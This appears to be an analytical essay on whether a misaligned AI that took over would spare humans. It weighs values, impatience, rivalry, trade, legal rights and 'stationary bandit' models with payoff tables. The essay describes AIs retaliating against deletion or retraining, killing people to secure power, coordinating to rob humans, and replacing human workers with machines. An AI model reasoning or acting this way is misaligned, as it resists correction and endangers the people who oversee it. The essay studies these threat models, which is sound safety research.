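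An AI that cares slightly about humans may not give up even a small fraction of its resources to spare them because, as a commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out, a billionth of the universe is still an enormous amount. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that valued humanity as much as a million stars would give up at most a million stars to save it, but a month's delay would mean losing at least 17 billion.

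Greenblatt answers that he means an AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has, even after learning how much that is. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, and that even people inclined to weigh gains against losses probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such restraint. The crux is therefore whether an AI's concern for humans would grow with its resources. If it stayed fixed, it would be no comfort that sparing humans took only a small share of them. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keep humans alive.

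### Impatience, rivals and weakness

All of these estimates treat a galaxy reached in ten billion years as being as valuable as one reached tomorrow. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would lose about 0.4% of the value of its plans by waiting a month, more than 200 million times the loss to a perfectly patient AI. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the main reasons an AI's slight concern for people might not save them. But he adds that most impatient AIs would also be more willing to accept a deal with humans and less interested in taking over, since much of the reward would come later.

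Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover is competition between AIs. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but a single AI that delayed could lose its place among them. Suppose two equally strong AIs are doubling in size every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It will then be half the size of its rival. If they divide everything in proportion to size, its share falls from a half to a third. If they fight, and m in the contest function is 2, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%. Either loss is billions of times greater than one part in 60 billion.

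The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, so that neither falls behind. Greenblatt therefore expects competition to kill people only if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting people would take a substantial share of each AI's resources. Soares doubts there will be a long struggle over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

A weak AI might also kill people to win. Christiano suggests that it might threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or that it might find no way other than killing them to be sure they were harmless. If killing most people raised an AI's chance of keeping power from 98% to 99%, its expected gain would be 1% of everything it hoped to control, or 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. A slight preference for human survival would not outweigh that. Greenblatt points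 out that killing people could also provoke a stronger response or lose the AI its human allies.

Christiano's last alternative is that an AI might have a goal other than getting the most resources. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might dislike humans. He considers each of these more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for their resources. He thinks the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths is closer to 50% than to 99%.

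Another participant in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated the odds of mass death and extinction if a misaligned AI took over. The participant first gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. The participant later revised this to a 40% chance that the AI would kill more than half of people and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%.

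Greenblatt published his 2025 notes during the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He put the chance that industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people at about 25%. In the comments, he later raised the chance that it would kill more than half to perhaps 35%.

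## Whether trade makes conflict too expensive

Even an AI that cared nothing for people would trade with them rather than take what they have if it gained more by trading. In the decision rule, T is the value of this trade. The optimists' argument holds only if T is large and stays large as AI improves.

### Strong states and weak ones

Garett Jones argued from the fact that strong states mostly trade with weak ones instead of seizing what they own. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a more general case. He notes that billionaires pay their workers and that some countries with hardly any army are not invaded. He attributes this to self-interest rather than generosity. In his view, war usually destroys more than a compromise gives away, so parties who understand their situation usually compromise. He adds that a very capable AI could get rich lawfully by charging high prices for its work,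 then spend the money on whatever it wanted, including paperclips.

A takeover might also fail, and Barnett points out that even planning one is dangerous, because someone may expose the plan. The danger grows with the number of allies. If each of 100 accomplices had a 1% chance of revealing the plan, it would have only a 37% chance of staying secret. An AI that recruited copies of itself would face less of this risk than one that needed human allies or AIs with other goals.

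How far the analogy applies to AI depends on why strong states refrain from invading others. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives several reasons in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything. Most of what an invader would gain is people and infrastructure, and it would take time and effort to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. War would also damage the invader, and its government would find it very hard to persuade its own elites and voters to support invading a friendly country. A single misaligned AI would have no voters to persuade, and it might plan much further ahead than any government. Peace between today's states is therefore only weak evidence about how such an AI would behave.

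Pessimists sometimes offer a different analogy, that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* that the obstacle is communication. Ants could do useful jobs in places too small for us to reach, but we can't tell them what we want or agree on a price. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other. This is a good answer to the claim that trade would be impossible, but it doesn't show that trade would keep humans safe, since European settlers could bargain with Native Americans and still took their land.

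### Why humans and an AGI would both attack

Salib and Goldstein try to show how law could make peace worthwhile. They start with the one-round game described earlier, in which each side attacks or ignores the other. Each cell gives the AGI's payoff, then the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AGI ignores** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

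Attacking pays better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000.

The payoffs reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker gets the resources the other side would have used, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Each side also aims to disable the other permanently, since a wounded opponent might strike back.

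Humans have an ordinary commercial reason to attack an AI. An AI company owns its system and all of its working time, so anything the system does for its own goals is a loss to the company. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather run one that shares 80%, so it has a strong incentive to delete or retrain the first. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone bears the risk that the old system retaliates.

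Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AGI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AGI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. They also consider giving it a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting its owner make it work. Suppose an obedient AGI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AGI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

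This peace is fragile. It depends on humans sharing with the AGI the 5,000 they would have gained by attacking it if it did not fight back. If that figure were 3,999, humans could not give the AGI at least 1,000 and still keep 3,000, so no version of the right would keep the peace. The AGI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans lose every unit it receives.

### How small trades could keep the peace

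Trade differs from such a transfer because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein model a sale in which each party gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one party cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without a court, each party does better by cheating, so the sale doesn't happen. If the victim can sue, a party that cheats alone gets only 2, and both parties prefer to keep the bargain.

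They therefore propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. For example, an AGI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would let it keep the computing time, and the right to sue for damage would stop people from using threats to get better terms. A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but a single grand contract not to fight would be useless because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

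Each side earns three units per sale, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the parties can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is then worth more to both than conquest.

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as they acknowledge. If humans are going to attack, the AGI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. The AGI must therefore be confident enough that humans will trade, and we can calculate how confident from their payoffs:

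| Number of sales each side expects | Total from trade | AGI trades if the chance of a human attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 71% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |

At 1,667 sales, the AGI would start a war if it thought there was even a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans would attack. At twice that number, it would trade even if it thought humans were more likely than not to attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could still force the AIs to work at that stage, so choosing to pay them would be convincing evidence of peaceful intentions.

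The result also depends on discounting, meaning how much less the AGI values later gains. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and suggest that including it would in general only raise the number of sales required. That is true if the discounting is weak enough. But if each sale is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of sales is worth only 3,000, which is less than an attack. In this model, trade can match an attack only if the discount is below about 0.06% per sale. That limit is about 20% a year with one sale a day, but only 0.7% a year with one sale a month.

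Trade deters an AGI from attacking only if a year's gain from trade, as a share of what an attack would bring, exceeds the AGI's yearly discount rate. A yearly risk that trade will end for some other reason raises that threshold, just as impatience does. If there is a 5% chance each year that a better machine will replace the human trading partners, the gains from trade have to make up for that too.

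Another problem is how the model counts past profits. In the model, an attacker ends with 5,000 however much it earned before attacking. In practice, it would normally keep its earlier profits and add the spoils to them. Attacking would then be just as tempting after 10,000 peaceful sales as on the first day, because the attacker would give up only future sales.

Suppose both sides know when human work will become worthless to the AGI. Once fewer than 1,667 sales remain, attacking is worth more than all the remaining trade. Each side can foresee this and would gain by striking just before the other does. The same reasoning applies at each earlier sale, so both attack at the start. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome requires a game without a fixed end. Uncertainty about when human work will lose its value may therefore help keep the peace, while a widely believed forecast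 could undermine it.

They also offer evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These findings make it credible that trade discourages violence between people who need each other's work, but we can't infer from them what happens when one party stops needing the other.

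### How strong the AGI can be

The AGI in this model belongs to the moderate-power class described earlier, whose abilities are roughly human, give or take a wide margin. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity and would gain nothing from trade. Salib and Goldstein say that humanity would die whether or not these systems had rights.

Salib and Goldstein also consider whether rights could turn a moderate-power AGI into a high-power one. It might trade peacefully for years, save its earnings, buy weapons or computing power, and attack once it was sure to win. Humans would then face a much worse war than the one they had postponed. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to invest in weapons and political influence or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs any general right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private.

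Salib and Goldstein argue that rights are still worth granting, because without them a moderate-power AGI would attack anyway. That prediction follows from the payoffs in their first game, which they chose partly because it is the hardest case to solve. If an AGI without property would have stayed peaceful or weak, giving it property could increase the danger, so the case for AI rights is strongest if we already expect a war without them.

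### Why the better producer still trades

The model needs humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every useful job better than people, and they rely on comparative advantage to keep trade going after that. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

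| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both hotdogs and buns. But in the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia saves an hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

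Salib and Goldstein think an AI would more likely be short of computer chips or energy than of time, since it could run more copies of itself, and that a great deal depends on which of the two is scarce. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers, but then it would have to use some of its chips to control repair robots instead of searching for primes. People don't need chips to live, so the AI might do better to pay them for the repairs.

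Suppose a repair takes the AI one hour on a chip and half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A human doing the same repair uses no chips but needs 5 kilowatt-hours, including food and heating. If an hour on a chip is worth 50 to the AI and a kilowatt-hour is worth 1, the repair uses resources worth 50.5 if the AI does it and 5 if it hires a human. If energy becomes scarce and the two values swap, those totals become 26 and 250. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the energy that keeps people alive.

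They think a more powerful AI might avoid this outcome by building fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the scarce resource. But an AI that could build reactors could presumably also build chip factories, and it might keep adding chips until energy or raw materials ran short again. So comparative advantage could support human wages for a long time if chips were much harder to produce than energy, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they would be.

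### Wages and safety

Ricardo's theory shows that trade makes both sides better off than they would be without it, but not necessarily well off. Suppose the people of Sylvania need their 30 hotdogs and 30 buns to survive, but can work only 40 hours. Trade reduces the work they need to do from 50 hours to 45, so they still starve.

As Yudkowsky points out, the usual arithmetic of trade assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but it was no longer always profitable to buy them enough hay. In another of his examples, Bernard Arnault would pay $77 for an Oreo only if he valued it at more than that and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, however much a superintelligence valued a human service, it would not pay more than it would cost to get the same thing from a machine.

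Armstrong's example shows how this affects safety. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, which would have taken the person 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. Both gain, but the AI could have used the person's 10,000 joules to make 500 videos.

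Over a day in which the person makes 100 videos, the AI saves 1,000 joules by trading, but it would gain 1,000,000 joules by taking the person's energy supply. Even if the person traded each video for one hamburger, the least they would accept, the AI would save only 1,500 joules. The AI prefers trading to leaving the person alone, but it would much rather take the energy.

Armstrong says that if history lasted only that one day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one-in-50,000 chance of success. That figure leaves out the trade the AI would lose by trying. Including it raises the required chance to at least one in a thousand, which is still very low. But the calculation also assumes that a defeated AI loses only the trade. If the AI had 1,000,000 joules of its own and would forfeit them in defeat, it would need slightly better than even odds. Armstrong's argument therefore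 applies best to an AI that has little to lose or is almost sure to win. He accepts that comparative advantage would lead the AI to trade if people already had some other protection against theft.

The person in this example depends more on property than on work. Because they already own the energy, they can always make their own hamburgers, and trade only improves on that. If they had to buy the energy with their work, they could not, because they would need 10,000 joules to make a video worth at most 20 joules to the AI.

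Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to land and sunlight. Europeans did not always get more from Native Americans' work than from the land the Native Americans lived on. Trade alone would save Earth only if people could use its sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with it, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

### When the value lies in property

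The most serious objection to Jones's analogy comes from the LessWrong reply described earlier. Once AI can do people's work, most of what a conqueror could gain is property, which is much easier to seize than labour.

For example, suppose a country produces 100 a year. Its stronger neighbour gains 10 a year by trading with it, but could instead conquer it at a cost equivalent to 40 a year. If it did, the inhabitants would flee or die.

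| | Before AI | After AI can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for work | 65 | 5 |
| Income from property | 35 | 95 |
| Cost of conquest | 40 | 40 |
| Conqueror's net gain | −5 | 55 |
| Gain from trade instead | 10 | 10 |

Before AI, the conqueror loses 5 a year, and the table understates this loss because it assumes that the property earns as much with nobody to work it. After AI, the conqueror installs its own AIs, pays 5 a year to run them and keeps the other 95. The gap in power between the two countries is the same in both cases, so the weaker one was safe before AI only because its people were worth more than its land.

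A conquering AI could also keep the benefits of trade by replacing the inhabitants with the same number of AIs, which could make the goods it used to buy from people. This is a problem for arguments that count lost trade as a cost of war.

The objection also applies to a human government with enough obedient AIs, because the same figures would hold for it, so the AI need not be superintelligent or misaligned. According to the LessWrong reply, political instability would begin well before all work is automated and would get worse as AI took over larger parts of the economy.

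The argument does not show that human work will soon lose its value, or that conquest would always be the better choice if it did. In the table, trade would again be better if conquest cost more than 85 a year. Barnett argues that if machines and factories become the scarce resource, a counterattack against them would do the attacker great harm, raising the cost of war. But the weaker side must be able to reach the attacker's factories, and humans might not be able to do that against a superintelligence.

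### What could still protect human property

AI will not replace all human work at once. Salib and Goldstein think people may keep an advantage in some jobs for longer than expected, because training data may be hard to get or robots may be worse than human hands at delicate tasks. During that time, an AI that killed people would lose services it could not replace. This period would be long if Timothy Lee is right that robots will take decades to replace workers, and short if Ajeya Cotra's forecast is right.

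But a transition protects people only while it lasts, because an AI that expects to replace them can trade until the replacements are ready and then attack. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to improve their defences or learn how to give AIs safer goals, but it would do harm if they spent it handing over control of factories and weapons.

Barnett's main answer is that there will be many AIs and they will need secure property among themselves. He expects AIs to vary widely in ability, because more intelligent systems take more computing power to run and many jobs don't require them. He also expects AIs rather than humans to enforce the law, under legal systems descended from ours. An AI that helped rob humans would set a precedent that could later be used against it. Newer models will one day make it obsolete too, and it would then want the law to protect its savings.

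Fear of setting a precedent would deter an AI from robbing humans if the added risk of being robbed later outweighed the gain. Suppose humans own 10% of everything and AIs divide it among themselves, making each AI about 11% richer. If the robbery adds more than a 10% chance that the AI will later lose everything in the same way, it would have done better to leave humans alone. If humans own only 0.1%, an added risk of 0.1% is enough to deter it. As humans become poorer relative to AIs, AIs gain less by robbing them, so a weaker fear of precedent is enough to protect humans.

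AIs might not see robbing humans as a precedent for robbing each other, and they could agree to rob only humans. Barnett replies that there may be no natural boundary between humans and AIs for such an agreement to follow, since some AIs will be no more intelligent than people, and AIs might just as easily divide into workers and owners. But being biological is a fairly obvious boundary, and Barnett's critics think superintelligent AIs would coordinate easily, particularly if they could give weaker AIs whatever goals they liked.

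Salib and Goldstein mention a historical case that supports both sides. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. As Barnett would predict, robbing one group frightened others. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower, and the country's trade suffered. But the Inquisition carried on, because it kept the money while others bore most of the loss. Similarly, secure property may be best for AIs as a whole but not for those strong enough to take it.

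Finally, AIs or their owners might want things that only humans can supply. Barnett compares this to the Amish, who earn money by selling novelty goods to people who have no particular concern for their welfare. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain tasks. In a very large economy, even a little of this demand would bring people substantial income. If the world economy grew to 1,000 times its present size of about $100 trillion a year, and 0.1% of spending went to human-made goods, people would earn $100 trillion a year, or about $12,500 each.

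Whether anyone could live on $12,500 would depend on the price of food and land, which AIs would also bid for. Population growth would reduce each person's share. The buyers would also have to care that a human had made the goods, since machines could produce excellent copies. An AI that cared about this would have a reason to keep some people alive and working, but not necessarily all 8 billion, and it might gain more by taking or taxing their output than by paying for it.

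## A superintelligence that chooses between stealing, taxing and paying

In most of the models so far, an AI either attacks people or leaves them alone. Human rulers have usually done something in between, taking much of what their subjects produce but leaving them enough to keep working. Thompson asks whether a superintelligence would do the same. His paper, released in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, is the most direct attempt to apply economists' models of predatory rulers to superintelligence.

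Thompson's AI is the indifferent paperclip maker described earlier, which needs zinc that humans own. He assumes that it can control any other AIs it builds, so it doesn't face the difficulty that restrained the AI in Gans's model. He then works through four games, weakening humanity's position each time.

### When humans can punish theft

In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can either do nothing or pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI. The punishment might be a fine, a limit on electricity and computing power, or the loss of a bond the AI had posted for good behaviour.

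The AI gains most by stealing without being punished, less by buying, and least by stealing and being punished. It therefore steals only if it expects humans not to punish it. Humans won't punish it if doing so would harm them more than the theft did. Suppose punishing the AI would harm humans by 20. The AI buys if the theft would harm them by 50, because their threat to punish is believable, but it steals if the theft would harm them by only 10.

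Thompson compares the second case to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI could exploit this tolerance by dividing a large theft into small ones. Ten thefts of 10 add up to 100, but none alone would justify a punishment that costs 20. Humans might punish small thefts at a loss to build a reputation for punishing theft, but Thompson's game has only one theft, so it can't model this response.

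### When humans can flee to a rival

The AI in the second game can evade any punishment, but other AIs of equal strength are nearby, and each can take only from the people in its own area. Thompson notes a resemblance to the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local government, in which households move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best, so a town that charges too much for too little loses residents. In Thompson's "market for theft", AIs similarly compete by offering to steal less.

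Each year the AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or "skim", which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. An AI that is patient enough skims, because it prefers a moderate income every year to one large haul followed by a low income.

The threat to leave works only if the rival would take less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might do so because it needed less zinc or was more benevolent. People must also be able to get away. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that the weak can boycott the strong if only the weak can move, but not if only the strong can. Software moves more easily than people do. Refugees could take their skills and some machinery to the rival, but not the ore, farmland or sunlight, so an AI that mainly wanted those would lose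 little when people left.

### The bandit who settles down

People in the third game have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates the rest or because the AIs collude. Thompson bases this game on the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who describes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) how he got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the large roving band led by White Wolf. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, even though the bandits soon left and Feng robbed his subjects all the time.

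Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since another bandit will take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year. He collects more in total because people who keep part of their output have a reason to go on producing.

Such a ruler will not take everything. Suppose people would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A 90% tax reduces output to 10 and brings in 9, while a 50% tax reduces output to 50 and brings in 25, the most the ruler can get. His subjects are better off than they would be among roving bandits, but they produce only half of what they would without taxes.

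Olson says the settled bandit has an "encompassing interest" in his territory. If he collects half of all income, he gains half of any increase, so he will spend $1 on roads or irrigation whenever this adds at least $2 to output. He will also forbid murder, because every subject pays him taxes. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle. This comparison helps Thompson less, since a rancher keeps cattle only as long as they earn more than any other use of the pasture.

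The economist Tyler Cowen was never fully convinced by Olson's theory. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that Olson treats the settled bandit much like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not behave that way. This objection is weaker against Thompson, who assumes the AI wants only resources. It would matter more for an AI that wanted to remake human society.

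### How patient the AI must be

Each year, the AI in the third game buys zinc, steals everything or collects a tax. Humans make no choices. Thompson's result depends on four quantities:

- S is what the AI gets in the year it steals everything.
- T is what it gets each year from taxing.
- s is what it gets each year after it has stolen everything, when people see little point in producing more.
- δ is the AI's patience, meaning the value it places now on one unit a year from now. If δ is 0.9, it treats 100 next year as worth 90 today.

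Buying never appeals to this AI, because Thompson assumes that it gains less by paying for zinc than by taking even the reduced output of people it has already robbed. The choice is therefore between taxing and stealing. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

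δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The condition is easier to understand as an investment. An AI that taxes gives up S − T this year and gets an extra T − s in every later year. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, it gives up 60 and gets 30 a year in return, a yield of 50%. It will tax unless it discounts the future by more than 50% a year, which means a δ below about 0.67. In the table, S stays at 100 and T at 40.

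| Yearly income after stealing everything (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes | Highest yearly discount rate at which it taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 35 | 0.92 | 8.3% |
| 39 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
| 50 | None | None |

In the last row, the AI gets more each year after stealing everything than it would from taxing, so it steals no matter how patient it is. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that T is greater than s. That assumption is safe for a human warlord, because once he has ruined his subjects, he has no others to take from.

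Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if this increased what it could extract from them over time, and it would not torture them if torture made them less productive. He presents this as protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it doesn't protect people against cruelty that makes them work harder, which employers pay for in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

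He also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for instance by announcing a fixed tax or a cap on its share. If people believed the announcement and invested more, raising output from 80 to 120, a 40% tax would bring in 48, compared with 40 from a 50% tax on the original output. Olson is more doubtful about such promises. An absolute ruler has every reason to promise never to confiscate property, but his subjects can't fully believe him, because no judge can overrule him. Thompson does not explain how an AI that no one can punish would overcome this problem.

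### If machines can replace the taxpayers

Unlike the warlord, a superintelligence could take everything and put its own machines to work. Suppose people produce 80 a year and the AI collects 40 of it in tax. Machines could produce the same 80. If the machines cost 70 a year to run, the AI is left with 10, as in the first row of the table. If they cost 45, it is left with 35, and a fairly impatient AI would get rid of the people. If they cost 30, it is left with 50, and any AI would get rid of the people.

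The 40 that people keep is in effect the wage the AI pays its human workers. Once machines can do the work for less than 40, taxing becomes the worse choice, however patient the AI is. Raising the tax would not help if 40 was already the most the AI could collect.

Thompson's model also assumes that people who are robbed of everything stay where they are and produce less, so the theft frees no land or other resources for better use. But machines don't need farms or houses, so an AI that removed people could cover their land with solar panels. If this brought in another 10 a year, the AI in the second row would receive 45 rather than 35, and it wouldn't choose to tax however patient it was.

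Thompson's defence, in a footnote, is comparative advantage. The AI might do better to use its processing power to design nanomachines or solve problems of interstellar engineering, and leave the zinc to humans, whose output it would then tax. But the AI could mine the zinc without its best processors by building simple machines with just enough intelligence to dig. It could then compare what it would spend on running them with what it would give up by leaving people their food, land and untaxed income.

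Thompson's paper has attracted little published discussion. Marginal Revolution's short notice, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed it as a contribution to a literature that still has to be built, but did not assess the model. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the relevant objection in *Dos Capital*, while discussing other economic work on AI. He argues that most of the assumptions of traditional economics fail if humans are no longer useful, and that people who rely on comparative advantage are usually assuming humans will still be useful for something.

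### Would a long-lived AI be patient?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because, unlike a human, an AI with backups has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He concludes that it would probably tax people rather than steal everything.

An AI that could last for a million years might still have a goal with a deadline, such as making as many paperclips as possible by the end of the month. It might also lose power long before it wore out, and backups wouldn't help if a rival controlled the computers that held them. Suppose a perfectly patient AI runs a 10% risk each year that a rival will overthrow it. It has only a 90% chance of collecting next year's taxes, so it behaves as if δ were 0.9. It would then tax people when s is 10 but steal from them when s is 35, provided it could turn what it stole into paperclips before the rival arrived.

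Olson thought that this kind of insecurity explained a great deal of bad government. A ruler who cares only about the next year will seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to want their king to live long. Olson found no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

Even a perfectly patient AI may prefer robbing people to taxing them if it can grow quickly. Suppose it can double its resources every year by building more factories. A unit it seizes now will become two units by next year, so it treats a unit next year as worth only half a unit now. In the first row of the table, it would earn 50% a year by taxing people and 100% a year by robbing them and investing the proceeds. Taxing would become more attractive if human output also grew very quickly, but Thompson keeps the payoffs constant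 and does not consider growth on either side.

Patience can even make things worse for people, because a patient AI is more willing to pay for machines to replace them. Suppose the AI can choose among three plans:

- Tax people, for 40 every year.
- Steal everything, for 100 now and 10 in every later year.
- Steal everything and spend the proceeds on machines, for nothing now and 50 in every later year.

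The table gives the present value of each plan to AIs that discount the future at different rates.

| Yearly discount rate | Tax | Steal | Steal and build machines | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 840 | 300 | 1,000 | Steal and build machines |
| 30% | 173 | 133 | 167 | Tax |
| 60% | 107 | 117 | 83 | Steal |

This AI taxes people only if its discount rate is between 25% and 50%. It replaces them at lower rates and ruins them at higher rates. Thompson is right that a patient AI would not destroy future income for a quick gain, but its patience protects people only if they are the best source of that income.

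### When the AI has only one chance to take

In Thompson's last game, the AI has no lasting interest in the people it meets. This might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc, so that none could expect to collect taxes on it later. The AI is then like Olson's roving bandit, and we might expect it to take everything. Thompson answers this with Leeson's study of trade in west central Africa.

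Leeson used the reports of about 20 European travellers from the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, most often with 70 or 80 people, travelled from the Angolan coast to villages in the interior to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns and could choose which villages to attack and disappear to the coast afterwards, so the villagers could neither defeat them nor punish them later. One traveller wrote that caravans "profited by rapine and robbery" in places where people had no guns.

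The villagers responded by keeping very little in stock, so a caravan that came to plunder would find hardly anything worth the journey. They left the rubber in the forest and the elephants alive until a caravan had paid for the goods in advance, usually with cloth, alcohol or tobacco. The caravan could return for the goods months or even years later. By then the villagers had used up the payment, so the caravan could not easily take it back. It also had a reason to protect villagers who owed it goods, since they couldn't repay it if they were dead.

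According to Leeson, credit of this kind was used throughout the trade, and legal exports from remote villages through Angola alone had reached nearly $4 million a year by the end of the century. He notes that travellers rarely mentioned such arrangements in the first half of the century, when slaves were the most important export, but often did in the second half. By then Angola had prohibited the slave trade, in 1836, and abolished slavery, in 1858, and ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. Leeson thinks the change came about because villagers could put off collecting rubber, whereas slave raiders wanted the villagers themselves, who were always there to take.

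This fits the theory well but does not test it, because the travellers did not count raids and the end of the legal slave trade probably changed the caravans' business in other ways too. Credit also did not end the violence. When one chief could not repay his debt, the trader seized ten men and ten goats.

Villages that held much of their wealth as livestock or slaves could not hide it in the forest. They demanded tribute from peaceful caravans, and Leeson interprets this tribute as a kind of insurance premium. If four caravans in five came to trade and the fifth stole goods worth 20, a tribute of 5 from each of the four would cover the loss. People could conceivably charge AIs in the same way, but the payments would compensate them only if they survived the theft.

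### From rubber to zinc

In Thompson's version, people first decide whether to produce a surplus of zinc or only enough for their own use. The AI steals any surplus, but if there is none, it would gain so little by stealing that it would rather ignore them. The AI can also pay in advance for zinc that people will make later. They keep their promise to deliver it because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they had.

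The AI pays in advance if the zinc is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people, even after allowing for the wait. If zinc is worth 30 and ignoring people is worth 20, the AI must value a unit delivered later at two thirds or more of a unit now. A more capable AI would probably have better uses for its resources. If that raised the value of ignoring people to 29, the AI would have to value a later unit at 97% or more of a unit now, and above 30 it would never pay.

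Thompson says that people are worse off in this game than under a permanent ruler. If his payoffs are comparable between the two games, they imply the opposite, because a patient AI pays for zinc in this game but only taxes it as a permanent ruler. The outcomes differ because people in this game can refuse to produce, whereas Thompson gives them no choices under a permanent ruler. If they could refuse there too, the ruler might have to pay them. It might equally force them to work, and so might the AI in this game if it were able to stay. The villagers' strategy worked partly because the caravans had to keep moving.

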